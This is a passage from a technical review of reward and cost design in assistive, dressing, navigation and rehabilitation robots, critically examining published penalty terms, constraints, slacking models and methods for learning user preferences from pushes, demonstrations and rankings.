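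Mulkana and colleagues kept w at 2 and added two more terms. The first penalizes abrupt changes in step size, or jerk. (The printed formula adds this term with a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward jerk.) The second, called the proximity reward, rewards the arm more for large steps when it is far from the hand. With both terms, violations fell to 0.2%, the median peak force was below 10 newtons, and the arm achieved its fastest safe completion times. But they added the terms cumulatively and never tried the proximity reward with w = 1, so the doubled force weight may have been unnecessary.

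They also compared this reward with two methods that treat the force limit as a constraint. SAC-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) checks each update against the limit.

| Method | Success | Violation rate | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 87.2% | 0.20% | 9.9 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 0.20% | 14.8 N |
| CPO | 33.3% | 2.41% | 6.1 N |

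The penalty performed better than both constraints in these results, but the comparison probably favored the penalty. The researchers chose the weighted reward after comparing five versions, and they describe no similar tuning for the other two methods.

Twelve healthy volunteers then took part in 360 handovers with a real arm, and the force stayed below 10 newtons throughout. A filter also limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules, which for a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms means a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second. Mulkana and colleagues say this guarantees a force below 50 newtons. But the force also depends on the stopping distance, and absorbing 0.30 joules in less than 6 millimetres takes an average of more than 50 newtons. Nobody tried the handovers without the filter, so the trials show that the reward and filter together are gentle, but not how much the reward contributed.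 Some volunteers also moved their hands slightly to help the gripper.

### A margin before the penalty starts

Where ContactRL's reward deducts something for every newton, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, use a flat fine. Their humanoid robot hugs people and helps them stand up, under an adjustable force limit of 5 to 15 newtons. It loses 6 points at any step where

F > limit + 10 N

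and nothing otherwise. The 10-newton tolerance is there to stop the robot from becoming too cautious. It is generous. With the limit at 5 newtons, the robot can press three times as hard before the fine applies, and beyond that point 100 newtons loses no more than 16.

As a second safeguard, the policy learns to imitate a model in which virtual springs pull the arms towards their target posture, and the model caps the pull at the force limit.

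In a simulated hug in which the other person tries to pull away, the force at the robot's hand settled at about 10 newtons with the compliant policy. It was above 20 newtons with a policy trained without outside forces and above 13 with one trained to withstand strong forces. On the real robot, a researcher with a force gauge needed 24.6 newtons to move the arms with the first of those two policies and 51.1 with the second. With the compliant policy, the arms gave way at roughly the 10-newton setting. Pressure pads on a mannequin also recorded steadier forces with the compliant policy, even when the robot hugged the mannequin off-centre.

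These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the other two policies also lacked the springs and the cap. On hardware, the robot occasionally exceeded its limit by 1 to 3 newtons, well within the 10-newton tolerance, so the penalty would not have applied. It may have mattered during training. Lu and colleagues chose the tolerance based on "empirical observations" and report no test of a smaller or larger one, so the idea that it prevents excessive caution remains a reasonable guess.

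### Passing people and stopping for them

A mobile robot can disturb someone without touching them. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, trained a small wheeled robot to cross rooms full of walking people. For each person closer than half a metre, it loses

0.15 × (1 − d/0.5) × (1 + v/v_max)

at every step, where d is the distance in metres and v the robot's speed. The last factor is meant to make fast intrusions worse, and per step it does. At 25 centimetres the penalty is 0.075 for a stationary robot and 0.15 for one at full speed.

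But a faster robot spends less time near the person. Suppose its top speed is 1 metre per second and it travels a metre while staying 25 centimetres from someone. With steps of 0.15 seconds, it loses 1.0 point at full speed and 1.5 at half speed, so the best policy under this term alone is to pass quickly. Squaring the speed in the penalty would reverse that, as it would for the movement penalty in Assistive Gym.

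Another term rewards the robot for giving way. When someone is within 1.5 metres and roughly straight ahead, a robot that has nearly stopped earns up to 0.1 per step, depending on how close the person is, and a moving one loses points. A robot parked 75 centimetres in front of someone earns 0.05 per step and loses 0.02 to the ordinary step penalty, a net gain of 0.03. Over a full episode of 500 steps that comes to 15 points, and the penalty for running out of time is only 9, so before discounting, the robot can finish 6 points ahead by staying where it is. This could have happened in training, because one of the scenes contains groups of people standing still.

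The trained robot did not resort to freezing, presumably because progress and arrival earned more reward. Its best version reached the goal in 95.1% of simulated test episodes and ran out of time in 0.7%. A conventional planner not trained on this reward froze more often. It stood still in 64.5% of the time steps when someone was in front, the highest share of any method, and ran out of time in 20.1% of episodes. Vaglio and colleagues point out that their yielding score gives credit for freezing.

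The penalty for contact with a person depends on who is at fault. The robot loses 50 points if it drives into someone in front of it and 3.5 for any other contact. The smaller penalty makes sense when a pedestrian walks into a stationary robot, but it also applies when a moving robot clips someone beside it, which can be serious for a person who is unsteady on their feet. It is also smaller than the penalty for being late, although either kind of collision ends the episode, so the robot loses the arrival bonus as well.

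Vaglio and colleagues did not remove any of these terms, so their results cannot show what each one contributes. But they trained the same network on the same reward with three learning algorithms. Across the algorithms, the share of time steps in which the robot yielded ranged from 32.4% down to 5.2%, and the rate of collisions that were the robot's fault, including those with obstacles, ranged from 3.3% up to 14.6%. A designer who changed a weight and the algorithm together could easily attribute the effect to the wrong change.

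A learned policy can also freeze. In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) had an industrial arm hook a bar off a moving conveyor. One of the methods they compared never removed the bar in ten attempts on real hardware. The arm kept away from the crowded area, and they conclude that the policy had learned to avoid collision penalties by barely interacting with the bar.

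Their own method includes a penalty that rises steeply as the arm nears an obstacle and a reward for moving away from obstacles. Removing both raised collisions from 1% to 7% and lowered success from 98% to 90% over 100 simulated runs. In ten runs on hardware, collisions rose from one to three and successes fell from nine to six.

### Penalty, constraint or filter in dressing

Research on robot-assisted dressing has the most direct comparison of penalties with constraints. An early paper, *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019), first reused a reward designed for characters that dress themselves, but its robots learned aggressive strategies that put progress ahead of safety. It then added a penalty on the largest force the person feels. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023) likewise subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each unit of force above a maximum.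 Its simulator's force units are not newtons, so that number can't be used directly on a real arm.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, started from that second policy, which sees the garment and the arm but does not sense force. To imitate the move from simulation to reality, they transferred it to a second simulator with different physics and tried several ways of limiting the force:

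| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average excess force | Training attempts in second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, unchanged | 0.77 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Force penalty, whole policy retrained | 0.58 | 7.5 | 7,987 |
| Force penalty, learned corrections only | 0.77 | 24.6 | 8,190 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 4.8 | 8,278 |
| Filter | 0.74 | 2.7 | 225 |

The original policy was trained with a force penalty, but in the second simulator it exceeded the limit by more than any other method. It received no force measurements, so it could not detect that the physics had changed.

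The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison of a penalty with a constraint, since both policies used vision and force and trained in the same two stages. The constraint cut the excess force by about a third and dressed slightly less of the arm. Results varied so much between trials that the difference in dressing may not be meaningful. The difference between the two penalty methods is far larger, so how a penalty enters training can matter more than whether the method uses a penalty or a constraint. Sun and colleagues report only one setting for each, so a heavier penalty might have matched the constraint.

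The filter works while the robot is moving. A separate model, trained on measured forces, predicts how hard the garment will press after each of many candidate movements. The system discards movements whose predicted force is above the limit and carries out the remaining one to which the original policy assigns the highest probability. If every candidate is above the limit, the system carries out the one with the lowest predicted force, so the limit is not absolute.

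Sun and colleagues then tested the filter on ten people in 240 trials, with a limit of 5.4 newtons. The average excess force was 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for two versions without the filter. The robot also dressed 81% of the arm instead of 71%. On real people the sleeve tends to catch, and steering away from high forces frees it. In about 4% of time steps, no candidate movement was within the limit.

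The participants held their arms still, which someone with a tremor cannot do. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the filter on simulated arms that reached for a pocket, scratched the head or made other movements. Over 1,680 trials per method, the policy dressed 37% of the upper arm with the filter and 36% without it. The filter predicts force one step ahead, which helps little if the arm has moved by then.

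The alternative to the filter was to retrain the policy on 204 recorded attempts, with force as an input and a force penalty in the reward. In simulation, the retrained policy dressed 64% of the arm, compared with 44% after retraining with vision alone, so sensing force helped. How much the penalty contributed is unknown because no version was trained without it, and the simulation measured only how far the sleeve went. Twelve people later tried the system in 264 trials. On the 48 matched sets of conditions, the retrained policy dressed more of the arm than the filter did, and participants rated it better for force and comfort.

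### Comparing the results

Limiting force or contact reduced task performance least where the harm also interfered with the task. A snagged sleeve pulls on the arm and stops the dressing, and an industrial arm that hits the conveyor usually fails to collect the bar. Limiting force reduced performance more in the handover, where touching gently conflicts with moving quickly. Doubling the force weight made the arm overly cautious until another term rewarded it for moving fast at a safe distance. Robots stopped helping when inaction lost few points and attempts often ended badly, as with the bar on the conveyor and perhaps the rolls without a speed penalty.

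Little is known about how sensitive these robots are to their reward weights. Mulkana and colleagues tried three values for force, and the other studies switched a term on or off, or used a single setting. None tested anything close to the hundredfold range that Jeon and colleagues covered with their running humanoid.

Many of these experiments also measure success by something the reward already includes. In the rolling study, a safe roll requires a straight spine, and the alignment penalty subtracts points for a bent one. The fall in safe rolls to 0% without the penalty shows that the penalty keeps the spine straight, but not that a 10° limit on spinal deviation protects a patient. The researchers chose that limit themselves because the medical literature doesn't define an acceptable deviation.

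The same overlap between the reward and the measure of success can make a useful term look harmful. In *Learning to Assist*, a simulated helper earns reward for copying recorded movements. Near the other person, a contact bonus replaces the reward for copying hand movements, so the helper can put its hands where they give support. An attempt counts as successful if both bodies stay within half a metre of the recording, which is close to what the copying reward measures. On ten recordings of people being helped in a bed or chair, removing the contact bonus raised success from 85.8% to 97.7%.

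The researchers then halved the other person's hip strength, a condition neither policy had trained for. The policy with the bonus succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the policy without it. On a second set of recordings, of people being helped up, removing the bonus improved success even when the person was heavier or had weaker control of their joints. Whether the bonus helps therefore depends on the person and the task.

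Ratings from the people being dressed avoid the overlap, because none of the policies had trained on those ratings. Participants in Sun and colleagues' trials rated how far they agreed that the dressing was comfortable. The median score with the filter was 6 out of 7, and scores were significantly higher than for either version without it. The participants were aged 19 to 36, and the researchers acknowledge that people who need help with dressing are likely to be older.

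## Exoskeletons and rehabilitation robots

Unlike a robot that pulls a sleeve up someone's arm, one that moves the arm itself hundreds of times a week may change how strong the arm is, because the person's muscles and nervous system adapt to what the machine does. Rehabilitation robots use that adaptation. After a stroke or a spinal cord injury, a patient practises reaching or walking with a motorised device attached to the limb, in the hope of later managing without it. Other exoskeletons are meant to help only while they are worn, not to make the wearer stronger afterwards.

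In therapy, a reward for accurate movement is risky because the robot can get the full reward by doing all of the patient's exercise. If a patient's hand has to follow a dot across a screen, the reward is the same whether the patient or the robot moves the hand.

### Slacking

Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines *slacking* as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when errors in movement are small. Because it is automatic, it has little to do with laziness. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, describe how a walking person adjusts from one step to the next:

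u_next = f_H u − g_H e

Here u is the muscle force on this step, e is the error in the height of the step, and g_H is how strongly the person corrects errors. The *forgetting factor* f_H is the share of the force that carries over to the next step. It averaged 0.76 in ten healthy walkers, so with no error the force falls by 24% at every step, and about a quarter remains after five steps. Normally the error returns as the force fades, and the person corrects it, but if a robot removes the error, the force keeps falling.

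Patients also seem to reduce their effort when a robot helps them. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) cites a study in which people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a fairly stiff gait robot than when therapists moved their legs by hand. Making the patient start each movement does not necessarily help, according to the review, because a patient can push just hard enough to trigger the robot and then ride along passively.

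Not every study has found slacking. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* (2013) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, neither stroke survivors nor healthy people came to rely on a robot that helped them lift their feet. The stroke survivors could see their performance on a screen at every step, which may have kept them working. The healthy group mostly had no screen, and the researchers suggest that 50 steps of continuous help may have been too few. But with a forgetting factor of 0.76, 50 steps should have been enough. A more likely explanation is that the robot was fairly soft and left some error for people to correct.

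### Charging the robot for its own force

Emken and colleagues wanted a robot that would prevent large errors without taking over. They had it minimise this cost on each step:

J = ½(x − x_f)² + ½λR²

where x is the height of the step, x_f the target height and R the robot's force. The weight λ sets how much force counts against error. In the terms of a written reward, −J combines a task reward for accuracy with a penalty on the robot's help.

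The lowest cost comes from a force of 1/(λK) newtons for each centimetre of error, where K is the stiffness of the leg. With their values, λ = 0.1 and K = 3 newtons per centimetre, that is 3.3 newtons. The robot has to choose its force before it sees the error, so it predicts the error from the person's learning rule. The resulting controller carries over a share f_R of its previous force, then adjusts for the last error and for the impairment:

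f_R = f_H / (1 + λK²)

The forgetting term therefore follows from the penalty on force. If λ were zero, the robot would forget exactly as fast as the person. With any positive λ it forgets faster, and here f_R = 0.76/1.9 = 0.40. The table shows how much force remains if there are no further errors or adjustments:

| | Share carried over | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
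| Robot with λ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Average person | 0.76 | 76% | 44% | 25% |
| Robot set to forget too slowly | 0.90 | 90% | 73% | 59% |

To test this, the researchers gave ten healthy people an artificial impairment. As each person walked on a treadmill, a robot pushed the left leg upwards on every swing with a force of about 6% of body weight. The same robot could help by reducing the push. Sometimes the researchers switched off all the robot's forces for one step without warning. A person who had learned to press down against the push would then step too low, and the size of this *after-effect* showed how much they had learned.

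The robot's help made the first errors much smaller and faded as people learned. But the help never reached zero, partly because the robot kept correcting the ordinary variation in healthy steps. The researchers then had the robot ignore errors within three standard deviations of each person's normal variation, or about 4 centimetres either way on average. After this change, the help faded to zero for all ten people, apart from brief returns after unusually large errors, and the after-effects were about as large as when people learned without help.

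Four participants also walked with the robot's forgetting factor, f_R, set to 0.90, which made its assistance fade too slowly. The robot eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push across the four, and the after-effects largely disappeared. It kept their steps accurate by countering the push itself, so they learned little.

Emken and colleagues acknowledge that healthy people adapting to a push within minutes differ greatly from patients recovering over months. They also point out that help slows learning, and that enlarging mistakes may teach faster where mistakes are harmless. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe experiments in which people with chronic stroke reached in straighter lines, at least temporarily, after a robot had exaggerated the curve in their movements. For exercises like these, a reward for accuracy during training would have the wrong sign, because the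 robot is meant to increase errors.

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested a forgetting term with 11 people who had long-standing arm impairments after a stroke. Their arm exoskeleton learned how much force each patient needed in each part of the space in front of them. When errors were small, the forgetting term reduced that force with a time constant of 10 seconds. Without the term, patients let the robot do most of the lifting. With it, they contributed more, and their accuracy fell only slightly.

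To choose the decay rate, the researchers asked pilot participants to stay passive and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target. They then used a lower rate at which it still could. Because a passive patient could reach the targets, task completion alone could not show whether the patient or the robot was moving the arm.

### Whether fading help improves recovery

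More effort during a session does not prove that a patient will recover better. By 2009, few studies had compared training methods directly. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer report larger gains from help that adapted to the patient's progress than from help that did not, but the comparison group came from earlier records. In mice with spinal injuries, one form of assistance as needed improved stepping slightly more than a fixed path did. A randomised trial in people with chronic stroke found no significant difference between a robot that assisted reaching and one that resisted it.

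The evidence against robots that do too much is somewhat stronger. The review cites two studies in which the walking speed of people with chronic stroke improved substantially more with therapists than with the Lokomat, a robot that drives the legs along a set path. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early Lokomat that did nothing to prevent slacking, and the other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive.

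*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti, who fitted a learning model to data from a clinical study. Patients whose data showed more slacking improved less on a standard test of arm impairment. This fits the theory, but patients with less capacity to recover may also slack more, so the correlation does not show that reducing slacking would have helped them.

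Assistance as needed is now common in rehabilitation robots, mainly because it gets patients to put in more effort. The evidence for this effect does not come from trials that randomly assigned patients to fading or constant help and then measured recovery. More effort may also not be enough for some patients. Reinkensmeyer reports that people with a poor sense of finger position, a problem for about half of stroke survivors, did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training.

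### A balance bonus that requires walking

Emken's and Wolbrecht's groups derived their controllers mathematically. Researchers later applied reinforcement learning to exoskeletons, mostly without testing it on patients. *AI-based methodologies for exoskeleton-assisted rehabilitation of the lower limb* (Coser, Tamantini and colleagues, 2024) lists seven studies that used it. Four ran only in simulation, one tested a single healthy person, and the other two included eight patients in total.

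Qin, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Control Method in Coordinated Balance with the Human Body*, trained a policy for a leg exoskeleton that patients would use on open ground, without a fixed frame to hold them up. At each time step, the final reward is

0.75 r_gait + 0.75 r_forward + 0.5 r_balance + 0.5 r_compliance

The gait term is higher when the joints stay close to a normal walking pattern. The forward term is half the distance, in metres, that the pelvis has just moved forward. The balance term is

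r_balance = 1 if the system is balanced and r_forward > 0.005, otherwise 0

"Balanced" means that the point where the ground effectively pushes back lies within the area the feet cover. The second condition requires the pelvis to advance by more than a centimetre per time step. Qin, Xing and colleagues added it to stop the robot from stagnating before it had learned to walk.

Without the condition, standing still in balance would earn 0.5 per time step, and moving forward by a centimetre would add only 0.75 × 0.005 = 0.00375. Counting only these two terms, a robot that lost its balance in 1% of time steps while walking would earn more by standing still. With the condition, standing still forfeits the whole 0.5, which gives the robot a much stronger incentive to keep moving than the forward term does.

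One drawback of the threshold is that the speed it requires depends on how often the policy acts. A centimetre per time step is a slow 0.1 metres per second at ten time steps a second, but 1 metre per second at 100, more than twice the speed in the researchers' trials. Another drawback is that the robot gets no balance reward when a patient stops to steady herself, which is when balance matters most. The researchers found that the threshold worked well in simulation, but they do not report training without it.

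The compliance term has a weakness at high forces. It is 1 when the force between person and robot is below 10 newtons, and otherwise

((f_max − f) / f_max)³

where f_max, the most the joint can withstand, is 300 newtons at the hip. The curve is steepest at low forces and completely flat at the limit. Going from 10 to 60 newtons subtracts about 0.2 points per time step after weighting, whereas going from 180 to 300 subtracts only 0.03. A reward that discouraged dangerous forces would curve the other way.

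The researchers introduced the terms in stages, first gait and forward movement, then balance, and finally compliance. The finished policy still sacrificed one aim for another. In one test with a push of about 60 newtons, it yielded and, according to a prediction network, would have lost balance. In another, it kept its balance, but the calculated force exceeded the researchers' safety threshold of 180 newtons. They therefore added a second network to correct such commands. In the second test, this network slowed the rise in force and kept the force within 205 newtons, still above the threshold.

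With random pushes during ten gait cycles, the complete system stayed balanced 96.7% of the time, compared with 89.2% for a controller that forced the legs along a fixed path and 82.9% for one that yielded to pushes. The fixed-path controller stayed closest to a normal gait. All the participants were healthy men of about 170 centimetres and 70 kilograms, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would perform with patients. In the simulation, the exoskeleton replaced the user's legs, and the reward had no term for the user's effort, so training could not teach the robot to leave some of the work to a patient.

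### Suppressing a tremor without stopping the arm

For someone with Parkinson's disease, the robot has to oppose one movement of the arm and leave another alone. Endrei, Földi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to suppress tremors*, simulated a soft suit that pulls on the upper and lower arm. Their reward is

0.5 r_axes + 0.9 r_tremor + 0.05 r_force + 0.05 r_smooth + 0.5 r_unwanted

The tremor term rises as the suit cancels more of the tremor's twisting force, or torque. The unwanted-movement term falls when the suit twists a joint in a direction without tremor. The force term is close to 1 when the suit pulls gently and falls towards 0 as it pulls harder, but even the hardest pull loses at most 0.05 points per time step. The suit can therefore use almost any force that noticeably reduces the tremor, so something other than this term has to keep the force within a safe limit. Endrei and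 colleagues recommend built-in torque limits for a real suit.

Anyone copying the reward should check two of the printed formulas. The axes term is meant to reward suppressing tremor in every affected direction, but as printed it counts the directions in which the simulation generates a tremor. That number is fixed, so the term cannot influence the policy. The smoothness term puts a positive weight on how abruptly the forces change, which would reward jerky pulling. The actual program may differ from the printed formulas.

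In 100 test episodes for each combination of affected joints, the policy reduced the tremor in all but one combination. The best reductions exceeded 99%, and the policy did worst on tremors that swing the shoulder forwards and backwards. The tremor was a sum of two sine waves with noise, added to recordings of four arm movements, and no patient wore the suit.

The simulation made the task easier in two ways. The policy received the tremor torque as an input, whereas a real suit would have to separate the tremor from the movement the wearer intends. Each time step also began from the recorded position of the arm, so mistakes could not accumulate. The simulation cannot test the researchers' suggestion that their approach keeps patients from relying too heavily on the suit, because a recorded movement stays the same however much the suit helps.

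### Tracking a healthy gait

Ou, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance*, limit what the robot can command. For each joint, q_S is the angle in the patient's own gait, q_H is the angle in a healthy gait, and the policy chooses β between 0 and 1:

q_cmd = q_S + β(q_H − q_S)

If the patient's knee bends by 35° where a healthy knee bends by 60°, β = 0.4 commands 45°. The robot never asks for more than the healthy angle. The reward is the negative of three weighted costs, all reduced near the end of each gait cycle:

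w₁‖q_A − q_H‖² + w₂‖q_A − q_cmd‖² + w₃‖a − a_prev‖²

The first is the gap between the actual angles q_A and the healthy ones, the second is the gap between the actual and commanded angles, and the third discourages sudden changes in the policy's output a.

Ou and colleagues call this assistance as needed, but the reward does not penalize assistance. If the joints follow their commands exactly, keeping β = 1 throughout makes all three penalties zero. The best policy then imposes the healthy gait on every patient at every step, regardless of how much they could do themselves.

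Adding a cost of wβ² would bring in the idea behind Emken's formula. For one joint that follows its commands, with a gap of D degrees between the patient's and the healthy angle, the best choice (ignoring the smoothness cost) becomes

β = D² / (D² + w/w₁)

With w/w₁ = 100, a 25° gap gets 86% of the full correction and a 5° gap gets 20%. Help would fade as the patient improved if someone kept measuring the patient's own gait.

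The researchers first trained the policy on more than 2,000 artificial gaits, which they made by adding weakness, stiffness and abnormal joint coordination to healthy ones. They then adapted it to a public dataset of 50 stroke survivors. The adapted policy's total squared tracking error was 20% lower than that of a policy trained from scratch, with reductions of 33% at the hip and 17% at the knee. The data came from real patients, but none of them wore the exoskeleton, so the test could not show whether they would reduce their own effort when assisted. More fundamentally, Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found no rigorous evidence that practising a normal movement pattern is the best way to stimulate recovery.

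### Saving the wearer's effort or preserving it

*Experiment-Free Exoskeleton Assistance via Learning in Simulation* (2024), published in *Nature*, reports the best-known result from an exoskeleton trained in simulation. The study trained a hip exoskeleton's controller on a simulated body with muscles, then used it on healthy people without first tuning it in human experiments. The exoskeleton reduced the energy they used by 24.3% when walking, 13.1% when running and 15.4% when climbing stairs. The later studies of the balance exoskeleton, tremor suit and post-stroke gait also trained policies in simulation, but none measured energy use in people.

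Energy use alone cannot show whether an exoskeleton is working as intended. A device that helps a healthy person climb stairs is meant to reduce the energy they use. The patients in the stiff gait robot used 60% less energy, but in their case the drop was a warning that they had stopped making an effort.

The same applies to a penalty on effort. Suppose someone's arm needs 20 newtons of support to reach a shelf, and the person can supply 12. The robot earns 10 points if the hand gets there, and the designer may add a penalty of 0.1 points per newton:

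| Who supports the arm | No effort penalty | Penalty on the wearer's force | Penalty on the robot's force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 20 N, wearer 0 N | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Robot 8 N, wearer 12 N | 10 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Robot 0 N, wearer 12 N, hand falls short | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Penalising the wearer's force suits someone with a permanent weakness who wants a cup from the shelf, but in therapy it would make the patient passive. *Computational neurorehabilitation* (2016) uses a cost of this form, αe² + βu², where e is error and u is effort, to represent a robot that moves a passive patient's limb. A moderate penalty on the robot's force suits therapy better, but above 1.25 points per newton the robot would score higher by not helping.

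A penalty on the robot's force can encourage the wearer to work only if the simulated wearer can respond. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance*, Luo, Androwis and colleagues (2021) trained a squatting exoskeleton with a detailed simulated human body whose muscles never actively contracted. They chose this because a user with a spinal cord injury or stroke may have little or no control over their body. The assumption is sensible for someone with complete paralysis, for whom the robot should do all the work. For someone relearning to squat, it means the case in the middle row of the table can't occur, because the simulated wearer never contributes anything. A simulator for therapy would need a wearer who works when errors appear and slacks when they vanish, and Emken's one-line rule would be a simple starting point.

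Assistive exoskeletons and therapy robots also need different tests. An exoskeleton has to work well while the person wears it, whereas a therapy robot has to improve how the patient moves without it. A fair test of a therapy robot therefore measures the patient after the robot is switched off.

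## What users want: corrections, rankings and home trials

Engineers chose nearly all the terms and weights in the rewards described so far. The people being helped could supply some of this information, for instance by pushing a robot arm when it moves in a way they dislike. A push is quick, but a program then has to work out which weight to change.

### From a push to a new weight

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup. The arm plans its path instead of learning a policy by trial and error, but it scores paths much as a written reward would. Each path has *features*, such as the cup's height above the table, and each feature has a weight. The planner minimizes the weighted sum of these features, called the cost.

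When someone pushes the arm, the program estimates the path that the push would produce and compares it with the planned one:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of pushed path − features of planned path)

where α is a step size. Suppose the height feature adds up the cup's height at ten points along the way. A path 10 centimetres above the table scores 100. A downward push lowers it to 8 centimetres, which scores 80. With α = 0.01, the weight on height rises by 0.2, so height now costs more and the arm stays lower for the rest of the journey.

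That is the right lesson if the person wanted the cup lower. But she may have pushed the arm because it was too close to her body, and pressed it down slightly as she did so. If distance from her is not on the list of features, the program can attribute the push only to the features it has. The arm then moves closer to the table and may stay just as close to her. Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not help, because none of the possible weightings includes distance from her.

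Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to ask whether the push was an efficient way to change the listed features. They estimate

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, and k is the number of directions in which a push can vary. The real calculation uses torques at the arm's joints, but a force in three directions shows the idea. Someone who pushes 9.8 newtons sideways and 2 newtons down could have lowered the cup with the 2 newtons alone, so β is only about 0.016. Someone who pushes 2 newtons down and 0.5 sideways gets a β of 6. The program converts β into a probability that the push was about a listed feature, and shrinks the change in the weights when that probability is low.

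To calibrate this, 12 people each corrected the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. β was significantly higher when the program had the relevant feature on its list. Pushes meant to correct an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a program that learned from every push would have learned preferences that people didn't mean to express.

Another 12 people, aged 18 to 30 and recruited on campus, corrected the arm while it was learning. The feature they had to correct was on the list in two of the four tasks and missing from it in the other two. Each person used both the ordinary update and the cautious one without knowing how either worked. The cautious update kept the arm significantly closer to the desired path when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two updates performed equally well when it was on the list (p = 0.9991). Participants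 reported less unintended learning with the cautious update, but they did not rate it significantly better for completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

The experimenters showed participants the desired path before each task, so the study tested how the arm interprets an assigned preference, not what people would have preferred themselves. The cautious update only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing. The longer follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), stresses that the robot still does not learn the behaviour the user wants, so the person who pushed the arm away would have to keep pushing.

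The efficiency test could also work against the people who most need the robot. If a tremor adds 3 newtons of sideways force to a 2-newton downward push, β falls from 6 to about 0.17, even though the person intended a correction the program could have learned. A program calibrated on people with steady hands may treat this person's corrections as irrelevant. It would need examples of the person's own pushes to tell a tremor from a correction about something else.

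### What a person is able to demonstrate

People can also teach an arm by steering it through a task. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who wants an arm to carry coffee upright but can steer it only with a joystick she finds hard to control. Her best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. A program that assumes she could have spilled less may infer that she likes spilling coffee.

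They call the demonstrations a person is able to give her *choice set*. The usual learning rule assumes that people tend to pick the best option they have:

P(demonstration | reward) = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the choice set

Here β measures how reliably people pick the better option. Suppose the program considers two possible rewards, one equal to the share of coffee left in the cup and the other to the share spilled, and starts with no opinion between them. With β = 5, her demonstration leads to these conclusions:

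| What the program assumes she can do | After one demonstration | After three identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 92% sure she wants to spill | 99.9% sure she wants to spill |
| Spill 75 or 100% | 78% sure she wants it upright | 98% sure she wants it upright |
| Only what she did | No opinion | No opinion |

In the first row, practice makes the problem worse, because each new attempt is treated as further evidence that she is passing up better options, even though she never had them.

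Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for people who always choose their best option. A program that overestimates someone's abilities can converge on the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. They therefore recommend underestimating. Waiting for the user to reveal her limits would take too long, because she is trying to teach the task well. If β = 5 and the only possible outcomes are tilting the cup and turning it over, the chance that she turns it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

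The method instead generates alternatives that would have been no harder than the real demonstration. It adds small random errors to the same movement, uses fewer joystick commands, or changes the commands less often. Most of these alternatives spill more than the user did, so the program infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

Ten students tested the method with a seven-jointed arm and a two-axis joystick. The experimenters made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, moving a cup sideways also tilted it. In another, random noise disturbed the arm as students tried to stack a marker. In the third, they could not rotate the gripper to get around an obstacle. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the method estimated the true weights more accurately than a program that assumed users had unlimited ability or one that considered only small random errors.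 Students also rated it significantly higher.

No participant had a disability, so the study shows only that the method can allow for a bad joystick. Fatigue, spasms or a limited reach might produce different kinds of easier alternatives. The method may also treat a real preference as a limitation. If someone demonstrates a slow feed because she likes to eat slowly, and most of the easier alternatives are slower still, the program may infer that she was trying to go as fast as she could.

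### Ranking what the robot does

Ranking takes less physical effort than pushing or steering. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) had people watch three robot movements at a time and drag them into order. The program treats each ranking as two choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. It updates its estimate of the person's weights with a choice rule like the one above.

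Choosing which three movements to show is harder. One established method, information gain, picks those whose ranking would give the program the most information. These movements are easy to tell apart, but they do not get better as the program learns. In simulations with 100 artificial users and 30 rankings each, their average quality stayed near zero. Another method, CMA-ES, picks new movements close to those the person has ranked highly. The options improve, but they become so alike that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues combined the two methods, using CMA-ES to generate candidates and information gain to select ones that differ.

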